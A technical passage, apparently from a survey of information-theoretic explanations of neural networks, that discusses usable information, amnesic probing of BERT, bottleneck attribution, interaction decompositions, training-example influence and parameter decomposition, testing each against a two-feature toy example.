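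Some of the information measures in earlier sections can be computed for single cases, not only as averages. Alemi and colleagues' penalty gives a number of bits for each image, and Morris and colleagues' unintended memorisation gives one for each text.

But pointwise information still depends on inputs other than the one being explained. Suppose a network's activation shows with certainty that a photograph contains a dog. The activation provides 1 bit of information about this if half of all photographs contain dogs, and 6.6 bits if one in a hundred does. The photograph and everything the network does with it are the same in both cases. A single number for the whole input also does not show which part of the photograph mattered, unless a further method divides that number among the pixels.

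### Information that a decoder can use

Shannon's definition places no limit on the computation needed to read a message. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, add one. They choose a set V of permitted predictors and find the shortest average code length for Y that any of them achieves, first without X and then with it. The usable information is the number of bits that seeing X saves. Kleinman and colleagues' measure is the case where the permitted predictors are small nonlinear probes. V must include the option of ignoring the input, so usable information is never negative. If V contains every possible function, usable information equals mutual information.

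An encrypted message illustrates the difference between Shannon information and usable information. With unlimited computation and a known public key, anyone could work out the plain text from the encrypted text and vice versa, so both carry the same Shannon information about any label. But a practical language program can get almost nothing from the encrypted version. Decryption therefore creates usable information, so the data processing inequality does not hold for usable information.

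The same thing can happen between two layers. Suppose the label is 1 when two binary digits differ and 0 when they match, with all four inputs equally likely.

| Representation | I(T;Y) | Usable by a linear classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Both digits | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| One unit that is 1 when the digits differ | 1 bit | 1 bit |

A layer that turns the upper representation into the lower one has done most of the classification, but I(T;Y) stays the same. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) makes the same point about labels encoded in a highly nonlinear form. Restricting the family of predictors V also makes usable information easier to estimate. Xu and colleagues prove that a finite sample gives a reliable estimate if the Rademacher complexity of V is low enough.

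*Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) uses a pointwise measure, which compares the code length of one label with and without its input. The difference is negative when the predictor would have done better on that example by ignoring the input.

The difficulty is choosing V. To explain a network's own answer, the relevant decoder is the rest of that network. Suppose V contains only the trained later layers and constant predictions. As long as the network predicts better than a constant, the usable information equals its advantage over the constant. This advantage is the same at every layer because the remaining layers always produce the same output. It therefore can't explain how the network reached its answer. A larger V, such as all linear probes, can distinguish between layers, but the count then measures what probes could do with the activations, which may differ from what the network does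 with them.

### Information that is present but unused

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether a network uses a property by removing that property and observing what changed. They studied BERT, a language model that predicts a word from the text on both sides.

1. Train a linear classifier to predict a property of each word, such as its part of speech, from BERT's final activations.
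2. Remove the directions that the classifier relies on from the activations.
3. Repeat with new classifiers until they do no more than one percentage point better than always guessing the most common class.
4. Pass the altered activations to the layer that predicts words, and compare its accuracy with the original.

The control removed the same number of random directions. In the experiment below, the input included the word to be predicted, so BERT's accuracy was 94% before any directions were removed.

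| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy | Most common class | Word accuracy after removal | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical dependency | 738 | 76.0% | 11.4% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 585 | 89.5% | 13.2% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 264 | 92.3% | 31.8% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 133 | 93.5% | 86.1% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
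| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1% | 59.3% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1% | 58.5% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Elazar and colleagues found that a probe could identify whether a word started a phrase with 85% accuracy, yet removing this information did not reduce the model's accuracy at predicting words. Removing information about the 12 parts of speech reduced accuracy far more than removing random directions. When they supplied the correct parts of speech separately and retrained the output layer, accuracy recovered fully, which suggests that the loss of part-of-speech information had caused the drop.

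The result for grammatical dependency is much weaker. Removing 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's activations leaves very little information of any kind, and removing random dimensions instead was almost as harmful. When the target words were hidden, the two kinds of removal gave identical accuracy. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) compared the original removal method with two newer ones. In two of three cases, removing random directions harmed the main task more than the original method did. This did not happen with the newer methods, which remove a property more precisely.

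The criticism mostly affects the claims that BERT uses a property, since crude removal can cause damage for other reasons. It matters less for phrase boundaries, where even crude removal did no harm. But that finding applies only to the final layer when the target word is visible. With the word hidden, removing phrase boundaries from that layer lowered accuracy by about one percentage point, and Elazar and colleagues found the largest effect when they removed them from the middle layers. BERT may have already used this information before the last layer.

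Elazar and colleagues' method also removes only the information that a linear classifier can find. When they removed part-of-speech information from one of the first seven layers, with the words visible, probes of later layers lost only 6 to 13 points of accuracy. They write that a model cannot use information if a probe does no better than chance, but this result shows that later layers can recover information that a linear probe misses.

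Achille and colleagues propose measuring what a network uses by its effective information, which is the information that remains when the weights carry as much noise as the task tolerates. This measures the strength of an influence but not its direction. In the earlier example, the output was centred on x₁ + vx₂, and the tolerated noise depended only on v². The effective information about x₂ is therefore the same for v = 1 and v = −1, although raising x₂ raises the output when v = 1 and lowers it when v = −1.

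### Two networks with equal counts

Suppose each input has two features, a and b, and both always equal the label, which is −1 or 1. The data then contain only the inputs (−1, −1) and (1, 1), which are equally likely. A network computes the score T = w₁a + w₂b and outputs the sign of T.

| Weights w₁ and w₂ | I(X;T) | I(T;Y) | Score for (1, 1) | Score for (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 0 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 2 | 2 |
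| 0 and 2 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 2 | −2 |
| 1 and 1 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 2 | 0 |

The network with weights 2 and 0 uses only a, and the one with weights 0 and 2 uses only b. They compute the same score for every input in the data. Any count of bits based on those scores is therefore the same for both networks, whether it is an average or a pointwise value and whichever decoders V allows. Amnesic probing on the data cannot distinguish the networks either, because removing a from the score also removes b.

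Counting the bits in the weights does not distinguish the two networks. On these data they have the same Fisher information and the same squared weight length, 4, so the Gaussian measure gives them the same number of nats. Their effective information is also the same. The Gaussian measure does distinguish them from the network with weights 1 and 1, which needs one nat less when λ = 1 because its squared weight length is 2.

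Both networks answer 1 to the input (1, 1), but one does so because a is 1 and the other because b is 1. They give opposite answers when the features conflict. An explanation derived from the counts alone would be the same for both networks, so it would be wrong for at least one of them. This establishes the argument's conclusion for these counts, even if there are good replies to every other premise.

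Broader data would allow a count of bits to separate the two networks. If all four combinations of features were equally likely, the score of the network that reads a would carry 1 bit about a and none about b, and the other network's score would carry 1 bit about b and none about a. I(X;T) would still be 1 bit for both. But a researcher would first have to think of a and b as candidate features and find inputs in which they differ. The researcher could then see which feature each network reads by running both networks on those inputs, without counting any bits.

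Real networks also select among equally informative features. *What shapes feature representations?* (2020) describes image classifiers trained on data in which two features each predicted the label perfectly. In every architecture, one feature was much easier to decode from the trained network than the other, which was sometimes harder to decode than before training. AlexNet favoured colour over shape, and shape over texture. Both features carried the same number of bits about the label, so that number cannot explain the preference.

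### Limits that researchers have stated

Quanshi Zhang's group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, which is unrelated to the random-label experiments, has drawn a similar contrast. In *Discovering and Explaining the Representation Bottleneck of DNNs*, Deng, Ren and colleagues (2021) include the work of Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby and of Achille and Soatto in their review of research on representation capacity, and write that earlier research mainly studied networks' maximum complexity, generalisation and robustness. In *The Interaction Bottleneck of Deep Neural Networks* (Deng, Ren and colleagues, 2025), they call the perspective of most earlier studies "macroscopic" and object that such work describes external behaviour without revealing internal mechanisms. The group instead divides the output for one input into contributions from combinations of input variables, and treats each contribution as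 a specific reason for the output. They do not try to prove in either paper that a count of bits could never provide such a reason.

A different limit appears in *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* (Achille and Soatto, 2025), which considers tasks where a program can check any proposed answer, such as proving a theorem with a proof checker. A solver could try every possible proof until one passed, without having studied any mathematics. The task itself determines which answers are correct, so training data have no uncertainty to remove. Achille and Soatto conclude that the classical information the data provide about such a task is "null".

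What the data do provide is speed. Let h be a sequence of reasoning steps that solves the task, T(h) its length, and ν(h) the probability that the model produces it. Achille and Soatto measure the time needed to find h as τ(h) = T(h)/ν(h). If learning from data D changes the probability to ν(h|D), the length cancels and the speed-up is

$$\log_2\frac{\tau(h)}{\tau(h|D)} = \log_2\frac{\nu(h|D)}{\nu(h)} = I_\nu(h:D)$$

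The right-hand side is the number of bits by which the data shorten the description of the solution. Suppose a proof has 100 steps and the data raise its probability from 2⁻⁴⁰ to 2⁻¹⁰. The data have then shortened its description by 30 bits, and the search time falls from about 10¹⁴ steps to about 100,000.

This reverses the aim of Achille and Soatto's earlier work, which penalised information in the weights to prevent overfitting. For tasks whose answers can be checked, they want the model to keep as much information as possible, because a fact that was useless in training may shorten a later search. They restrict the theory to these tasks and acknowledge that most real problems also involve uncertainty that only data can reduce. For example, a model asked for someone's phone number usually has no way to check its guesses.

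The new count applies to a single solution and accounts for computation, so it avoids two of the objections to Shannon's measure. But it explains how quickly a model can find a solution, not why the solution takes the form it does. Two different proofs with the same probabilities before and after training have the same count. Reading the reasoning steps might tell us more, although Achille and Soatto point out that the steps need not be meaningful, since a model may reach the right answer after producing only dots.

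### What the theories were meant to explain

Defenders of these theories can accept the two-feature example and reply that the theories were never meant to explain single answers. Achille and colleagues say they aim to explain how information, invariance and generalisation are related during training. Generalisation concerns performance over a whole population of inputs, so an average is the right kind of quantity for it. A description-length bound can show why a network from one training run should do well on new images and a network with the same architecture from another run should not, without identifying which features of an image either network uses.

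The theory of invariance predicts how a representation responds to some changes in the input. If the input determines the label, and a representation is both sufficient and minimal, then all the information the representation contains about the input is information about the label. Moving a black square across a handwritten digit therefore cannot change the representation, as long as the digit stays readable.

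A representation can carry no information about a nuisance and still change whenever the nuisance changes. Let the label be a fair coin flip and the nuisance a second, independent one. If the representation records only whether the two coins match, it carries no information about the nuisance, yet turning over the second coin always changes it. Requiring the representation to be sufficient for the label excludes this case, because whether the coins match carries no information about the label either.

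The prediction covers only inputs that can occur in the data. The network that reads a and the one that reads b are both sufficient and minimal, and they disagree only on inputs that never occur in the data. Ordinary trained networks are also far from minimal, as the reconstructions from late layers showed, so the prediction is at best approximate for them.

Counts can also rule out some explanations of a single answer. If a layer really carried only 1 bit about an image, it could not pass on both the exact colour and the position of an object. If a language model reliably gives a random ten-digit phone number that is not in the prompt, its weights must hold most of the number's 33 bits. This shows that the model recalled the number, but not which words in the prompt triggered the recall or what the model would have answered if one of them had been different.

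## Methods that apply the count to a single input

The network that reads a and the network that reads b have the same counts because a and b never differ in the data, so the counts can't be used to tell the networks apart. Several methods avoid this problem by changing one thing at a time, such as part of an input, a training example or a piece of the weights, and measuring the effect. Some report the effect in bits. The previous section tested explanations by whether they predict what happens after a change, and this section applies the same test to each method's result.

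### Bits at each location of an image

*Restricting the Flow* (Schulz, Sixt and colleagues, 2020) applies the information bottleneck to one image at a time in an already trained network.

1. Choose an intermediate layer, and record the mean and variance of each unit over many images.
2. For the image in question, replace each activation r with λr + (1 − λ)ε, where ε is Gaussian noise with that unit's mean and variance. At λ = 1 the activation passes unchanged, and at λ = 0 only noise passes.
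3. Start with every λ at about 0.993. Adjust them in ten steps of gradient descent to lower the cross-entropy for the target class plus β times an information penalty. The network's weights stay fixed.
4. Add up the penalty over all the units at each location, and stretch the resulting map to the size of the image.

The penalty is the variational upper bound that Alemi and colleagues used in training. If u is the number of standard deviations between an activation and its mean, one unit contributes, in nats,

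$$-\ln(1-\lambda)+\tfrac12\big[(1-\lambda)^2+\lambda^2u^2-1\big]$$

| λ | Bits at u = 0 | Bits at u = 1 | Bits at u = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.46 | 0.64 | 2.08 |
| 0.9 | 2.61 | 3.19 | 7.87 |

An unusual activation therefore gets more bits than a typical one that passes through the same amount of noise. As with pointwise information, the bit count for one image depends partly on the other images.

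In one example from Schulz and colleagues, the method assigned up to 3 bits per pixel to the monkeys' faces in a photograph and almost none to a tree. They compared the method with ten baselines on two ImageNet classifiers. For the degradation score, they replaced square tiles of the image with a constant, once from most to least relevant and once in the reverse order, and measured the area between the two curves of the network's confidence. With a good map, confidence falls quickly in the first case and slowly in the second. They also counted how many of the n highest-scoring pixels lay inside the box around the labelled object, where n is the number of pixels in the box. The table shows results for tiles of 14 by 14 pixels.

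| Method | Degradation, ResNet-50 | Degradation, VGG-16 | Inside the box, ResNet-50 | Inside the box, VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0 | 0 | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| Blanking one patch at a time | 0.231 | 0.404 | 34.1% | 35.8% |
| GuidedGrad-CAM, based on gradients | 0.577 | 0.576 | 46.8% | 41.9% |
| Bottleneck, one image at a time | 0.571 | 0.585 | 62.0% | 59.3% |

The bottleneck's large lead is on the box test, which scores a map on how well it finds the object, even if the network relied on something else. Schulz and colleagues mention that a network might recognise a locomotive by its tracks, and a correct map of that network would do badly on this test. The degradation score comes closer to measuring what happens after a change. On that score the bottleneck is about level with GuidedGrad-CAM, even though Schulz and colleagues tuned the bottleneck's settings on it and used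 the published settings for the baselines. *Inserting Information Bottlenecks for Attribution in Transformers* (Jiang, Tang and colleagues, 2020) applied the method to BERT, where it beat two competing methods in degradation tests on four datasets.

The method does separate the two networks from the previous section. Suppose the noise acts directly on a and b. The bits assigned to each depend on how much noise it can take without affecting the score. In the network with weights 2 and 0, noise can replace b completely, so b gets zero bits and a gets them all. The other network gives the reverse. This works because the noise disturbs a and b independently, producing combinations that never occur in the data.

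Schulz and colleagues guarantee that the network does not need a region with zero bits for its prediction, but they add that it may still use the region when there is no noise. For example, if a network answers 1 whenever a or b is positive, then for the input (1, 1) noise can replace either feature without changing the answer, but not both. A map may give all its bits to a, and a reader might conclude that b played no part. Schulz and colleagues note that this can happen when a photograph contains several copies of an object, because the method may discard some of the evidence.

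The guarantee also applies to locations in the intermediate layer. A unit there responds to a patch of surrounding pixels, so the pixels beneath a location with zero bits may still be relevant. The number of bits depends on β as well as on the image. When Schulz and colleagues raised β far enough, the ResNet-50 map became uniform and the probability of the correct class fell to zero.

After the adjustment, the network usually gives the target class a probability close to 1, even if the probability was lower for the original image. In that case, the noise has removed evidence against the class. The map therefore shows a set of locations that is enough to predict the class, but not how conflicting evidence affected the network's output.

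### How far each pixel can vary

The bottleneck map covers the path from an intermediate layer to the output. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Layerwise Information Discarding of Neural Networks*, examine the path from the input to the layer. They add independent Gaussian noise to every pixel of one image and look for the largest noise that keeps the layer's activation within a fixed average distance of its original value. If σᵢ is the standard deviation of the noise on pixel i, the entropy of that noise, in nats, is

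$$H_i = \ln\sigma_i + \tfrac12\ln(2\pi e)$$

Training maximises the sum of the entropies Hᵢ while holding the average distance constant. A pixel with a high Hᵢ can change a lot without affecting the layer, so the layer has discarded much of the pixel's information. Like the Gaussian code for weights, this method measures how much noise the network tolerates, but here the noise is in the input.

When the activation depends linearly on the pixels, the best σᵢ is proportional to 1/gᵢ, where gᵢ is the distance the activation moves when pixel i changes by one unit, so a pixel with half the influence gets twice the noise and loses one more bit of information. For small noise, the map is therefore close to a map of the logarithm of gradient size, which shows how much each pixel influences the activation but not in which direction.

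Ma and colleagues tested nine networks and found that deeper ones usually discarded more information than shallow ones. Pruning a VGG-16 made it discard less, which they suggest could leave it more sensitive to noise. Training an AlexNet to imitate a larger network also made it discard less. They then divided the weights of one layer by four and multiplied the next layer's by four, which leaves the output unchanged. This changed the magnitudes of several gradient-based maps but not their own measure, because it scales the permitted distance to the layer's response to small noise. Their measure therefore avoids the rescaling problem that affected Saxe and colleagues' linear unit and the measures of flatness.

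A later version, *Quantification and Analysis of Layer-wise and Pixel-wise Information Discarding* (2022), relates the measure to accuracy using "concentration", the average amount discarded per background pixel minus the average per object pixel. Networks with higher concentration usually classified more accurately. That comparison is between whole networks, so it does not test whether the map for one image is correct.

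The map makes a testable prediction about a single image. If a pixel has a large σᵢ, changing that pixel within its range should barely move the layer. If no connections bypass the layer, the output can change only as much as that small movement allows. But the method adds noise to each pixel independently, so it misses changes that involve several pixels at once. Suppose a unit computes the difference between two neighbouring pixels. Brightening both equally has no effect on the unit, so it has discarded all information about their overall brightness. But independent noise on either pixel changes the difference, so the method measures little information loss for either pixel.

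Ma and colleagues use a second measure for the information a decoder can recover from the layer. This information may include pixels the layer did not use. They also give the opposite example of a unit that adds up all the pixels. The unit uses every pixel, but a decoder cannot recover any single pixel from the sum.

### Interactions between parts of the input

A map of separate pixels or words cannot show that two words matter only together. Quanshi Zhang's group measures such effects by masking parts of the input. Let v(L) be the network's output when only the variables in the set L are visible. The AND interaction of a set T is

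$$I(T)=\sum_{L\subseteq T}(-1)^{|T|-|L|}\,v(L)$$

For two words, the interaction is v(both) − v(first) − v(second) + v(neither). Suppose a classifier reads the phrase "not good" and outputs the log-odds that a review is positive. The output is 0 with both words masked, −0.5 for "not" alone, 2 for "good" alone and −1.5 for the whole phrase. The single-word terms are −0.5 and 2, and the interaction is −1.5 + 0.5 − 2 + 0 = −3. Each of the four outputs is the sum of the terms whose words are all visible.

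In *Randomness of Low-Layer Parameters Determines Confusing Samples in Terms of Interaction Representations*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) combine AND terms, which count when every variable in a set is visible, with OR terms, which count when at least one is. They cite a theorem that these terms match the network's output on all 2ⁿ masked versions of an input with n variables, and conclude that the terms can roughly be considered the patterns the network uses.

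The theorem alone cannot support this conclusion, because the same formula matches any list of 2ⁿ numbers, including random ones. In the two-word case, three terms and a starting value fit four outputs. The main reply to this objection is that the terms are sparse. The evidence is a proof that, under certain conditions, the number of terms above a threshold grows roughly as n to the power κ, with measured values of κ between 0.9 and 1.2. Going from 10 variables to 20 raises n^1.2 from about 16 to 36, while the number of possible AND terms goes from 1,024 to about a million. A random function would not usually have so few large terms, so if sparsity holds for the network in question, it is a real finding about trained networks.

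Sparsity does not always single out one explanation. Both columns below match the four outputs for "not good".

| Visible words | AND terms only | AND and OR terms |
|---|---|---|
| "not" | −0.5 | −2.5 |
| "good" | 2 | 0 |
| Both words | −3 | −1 |
| At least one word | 0 | 2 |

Each column has three nonzero terms whose absolute values add up to 5.5. Zhang and colleagues choose between such decompositions with a loss similar to LASSO, which penalises that sum, so the loss would be the same for both columns. Yet "good" has a strong effect of its own in one column and none in the other.

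The terms also depend on how a variable is masked. The group replaces a masked variable with its average over many samples, and defends this as the usual practice. If masking "not" in another way lowered the output for "good" from 2 to 1, the interaction would be −2 instead of −3. The decomposition predicts outputs only for the masked versions it was fitted to, so it makes no prediction about "very good". It also doesn't describe how the layers produce the effect.

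The computation required also limits the method. A 224 × 224 image has 50,176 pixels. In their 2021 work on the representation bottleneck, Deng and colleagues divided each image into a 16 × 16 grid of patches and treated each patch as one variable. This still leaves 2²⁵⁶, or about 10⁷⁷, masked versions, so they estimated averages from random samples.

### Simple, complex and middling interactions

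In their 2021 work, Deng and colleagues computed the two-variable interaction for a pair of patches while m other patches were also visible, and averaged over all choices of those m. The interaction was strong when fewer than a tenth or more than nine-tenths of the patches were visible, and weak when about half were. They found this U-shaped curve in several image classifiers and in small networks for tabular data, and named it the representation bottleneck. They contrasted this with people, who learn little from a few scattered patches and a lot from half the picture.

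In 2025, Deng and colleagues extended the result to vision transformers, language classifiers such as BERT and networks for 3D shapes, and proposed a cause. With n variables there are C(n − 2, m) ways to choose the m others, which is by far the most at middling m. If the gradients for different choices point in unrelated directions and average zero, they mostly cancel, and the learning signal is proportional to

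$$\frac{n-m-1}{\sqrt{\binom{n-2}{m}}}$$

For n = 12, the signal is about 3% of its m = 0 value at m = 5 and about 9% at m = 10. For 256 patches, the formula would make the signal at middle values of m about 10³⁸ times weaker than at m = 0. Deng and colleagues fit the measured curves by replacing n with a much smaller effective number, arguing that networks learn redundant features. The close match between theory and measurement is therefore partly due to this adjustment.

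The same cancellation may affect the measurement itself. Suppose the network is replaced by a table that gives an independent random score to every masked version of an input with 12 variables. The interaction at m = 5 is an average of 252 independent values, so it is typically √252 ≈ 16 times smaller than at m = 0 or m = 10. The table therefore produces a U-shaped curve without any learning. Real networks are not random tables, so the example does not refute the learning explanation, but it makes the curve's shape weak evidence for it. An untrained network would be a useful control. Deng and colleagues show curves during training, and the U shape is already present by epoch 10.

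The experiments with modified losses are more informative. Networks trained to rely on interactions with few visible patches generalised and resisted adversarial changes better, while those trained to rely on interactions with many visible patches fitted the training data better. The number of variables involved in a pattern therefore seems related to how reliable it is.

Zhang and colleagues use the count to judge individual inputs. In four networks, complex interactions, meaning those among many variables, carried over from training to test data less well than simple ones. Once test loss began to diverge from training loss, complex interactions with opposing effects appeared, but only on some inputs, which the paper calls confusing samples. Networks with similar accuracy had very different sets of confusing samples. Two networks given the same first layer from a trained network had similar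 confusing samples, even when their remaining layers were trained on separate sets of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. Changing the later layers or the architecture had less effect.

For a single prediction, this gives a warning that the answer depends on patterns unlikely to recur. The warning would be useful if it identified errors that low confidence misses, and Zhang and colleagues find some confusing samples that the network classifies with high confidence. However, they present the overlap between networks as scatter plots and give no error rate for the flagged inputs, so it is unclear how useful the warning is. The experiment with shared layers also copies trained weights, so it shows the influence of early layers more directly than that of their random starting values.

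### What one training example contributes

These methods all change the input, but an answer can also be explained by a particular training example that caused it. In 2021, Harutyunyan and different co-authors, including Achille and Soatto, introduced smooth unique information, which measures the example's effect in nats by comparing a network trained on the whole dataset with one trained without the example.

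Like I(w;D), this comparison is informative only with noise, so Harutyunyan and his co-authors add Gaussian noise to the result of training. If removing example i moves the weights from w to w₋ᵢ, and the noise has standard deviation σ in every direction, the information is

$$\frac{\|w-w_{-i}\|^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

A second version adds the noise to the predictions and measures how much the predictions on other inputs change when an example is removed. Retraining once for every example would take too much computation, so the method replaces the network with a linear approximation around its starting weights, which gives a formula for the effect of removing an example.

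Suppose a model estimates the mean of 100 numbers, and σ is 0.1. A number 1 unit from the average of the others moves the estimate by 0.01 and contributes 0.005 nats. A number 10 units away moves it by 0.1 and contributes 0.5 nats, a hundred times as much. Mislabelled or unusual examples tend to contribute more for the same reason, which makes the measure useful for checking a dataset.

The prediction version is better than the weight version for understanding a network's answer, because it ignores a training image copied into spare weights that never affect the output. Restricted to one test input, it measures how much the answer to that input would change if the network had never seen a given training example. A researcher can check this prediction by retraining without the example. But the measure squares the difference, so the researcher needs the unsquared difference to know whether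 the example pushed the answer up or down.

If a mislabelled image appears twice in the training set, removing one copy may leave the memorised label intact, because the other copy still supplies it. Each copy then has almost no unique information, though together they determine the answer. Removing examples in groups would detect such duplicates, but the number of groups grows as quickly as the number of masked inputs.

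### Splitting the weights into components

Parameter decomposition is an attempt to explain a network through its weights. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) treats the weights as a sum of components, each with as many parameters as the whole network but a simple structure, and trains the components to meet three requirements.

1. Together they add up to the original weights.
2. For any one input, a few of them are enough to reproduce the network's output. The method uses gradients to estimate which components matter for that input, and switches off the rest.
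3. Each component is as simple as possible, which in practice means that its weight matrices have low rank.

The aim is a short description of what the network does on each input. If one of 100 components is active, identifying it takes log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6 bits, and describing it takes few bits if it is simple. This description covers only the components that a given input uses, whereas Hinton and van Camp's description length covers the weights needed for the whole dataset. The selection of components also depends on the input, unlike Merullo and colleagues' curvature edit, which removes the same directions for every input.

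The researchers tested the method on three toy models whose mechanisms they knew in advance. One stores five features in two dimensions, and the method found a component for each feature. Another computes 100 simple functions with only 50 hidden units, so no function has a unit of its own. The method separated the functions into different components to a good approximation. The third model spreads its computation over two layers, and single components covered both. The paper lists the amount of computation required, sensitivity to training settings and the quality of the attributions among the unsolved problems.

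The attributions matter because a gradient describes only the effect of small changes, and switching off a component is a large change. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, a follow-up from the same year, replaces gradients with a learned estimate of how much each component matters for an input. During training, it removes the components it estimates to be unimportant by random amounts and penalises any change in the output. A successful decomposition must therefore account for the effects of many partial removals as well as the effect of removing all those components at once.

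For the network with weights 2 and 0, the whole weight vector is one component, which computes 2a. Running this component on (1, −1), which never occurs in the data, gives the correct score of 2. For the network with weights 1 and 1, one component containing both weights gives a shorter description than two separate ones, because a and b always agree in the data. If the data also included inputs where only a or only b was nonzero, separate components might do better. So the decomposition depends on the inputs used to find it, even though the components always add up to the same weights.

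### Predictions after a change

| Method | Change | What the result predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck attribution | Replace zero-bit locations in a layer with noise | The network still gives the target answer |
| Information discarding | Add small independent noise to the pixels | The layer's activation stays within a set distance |
| Interactions | Mask any set of input variables | The output score for that masked input |
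| Smooth unique information | Remove one training example and retrain | The size of the change in weights or predictions |
| Parameter decomposition | Remove components that the input does not need | The output stays nearly the same |

Bottleneck attribution and information discarding show where in the image the relevant information lies, and smooth unique information shows where in the training set it lies. These methods mostly predict what can change without consequence. They give little idea of what the network would output if an important region of the image showed something else.

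Interactions also give the size and direction of the change for each combination of masked variables. They summarise the network's behaviour around one input, so two networks that produce the same outputs by different calculations have the same interaction terms. Parameter decomposition is the only one of the five methods designed to isolate the calculation.

The methods differ in what they could show about the model that added 20, 80 and 160 and got 220. A bottleneck map could show that the answer needed all three numbers. Interactions could show how the model's confidence in 220 depends on each combination of them, but not what the model would answer if 80 were replaced with 90, because that replacement is not a form of masking. If researchers found a component that performs the addition, they could run it with 90 in place of 80 and compare its output with the whole model's. Finding such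 a component is much harder in a language model than in a toy model with 50 hidden units.
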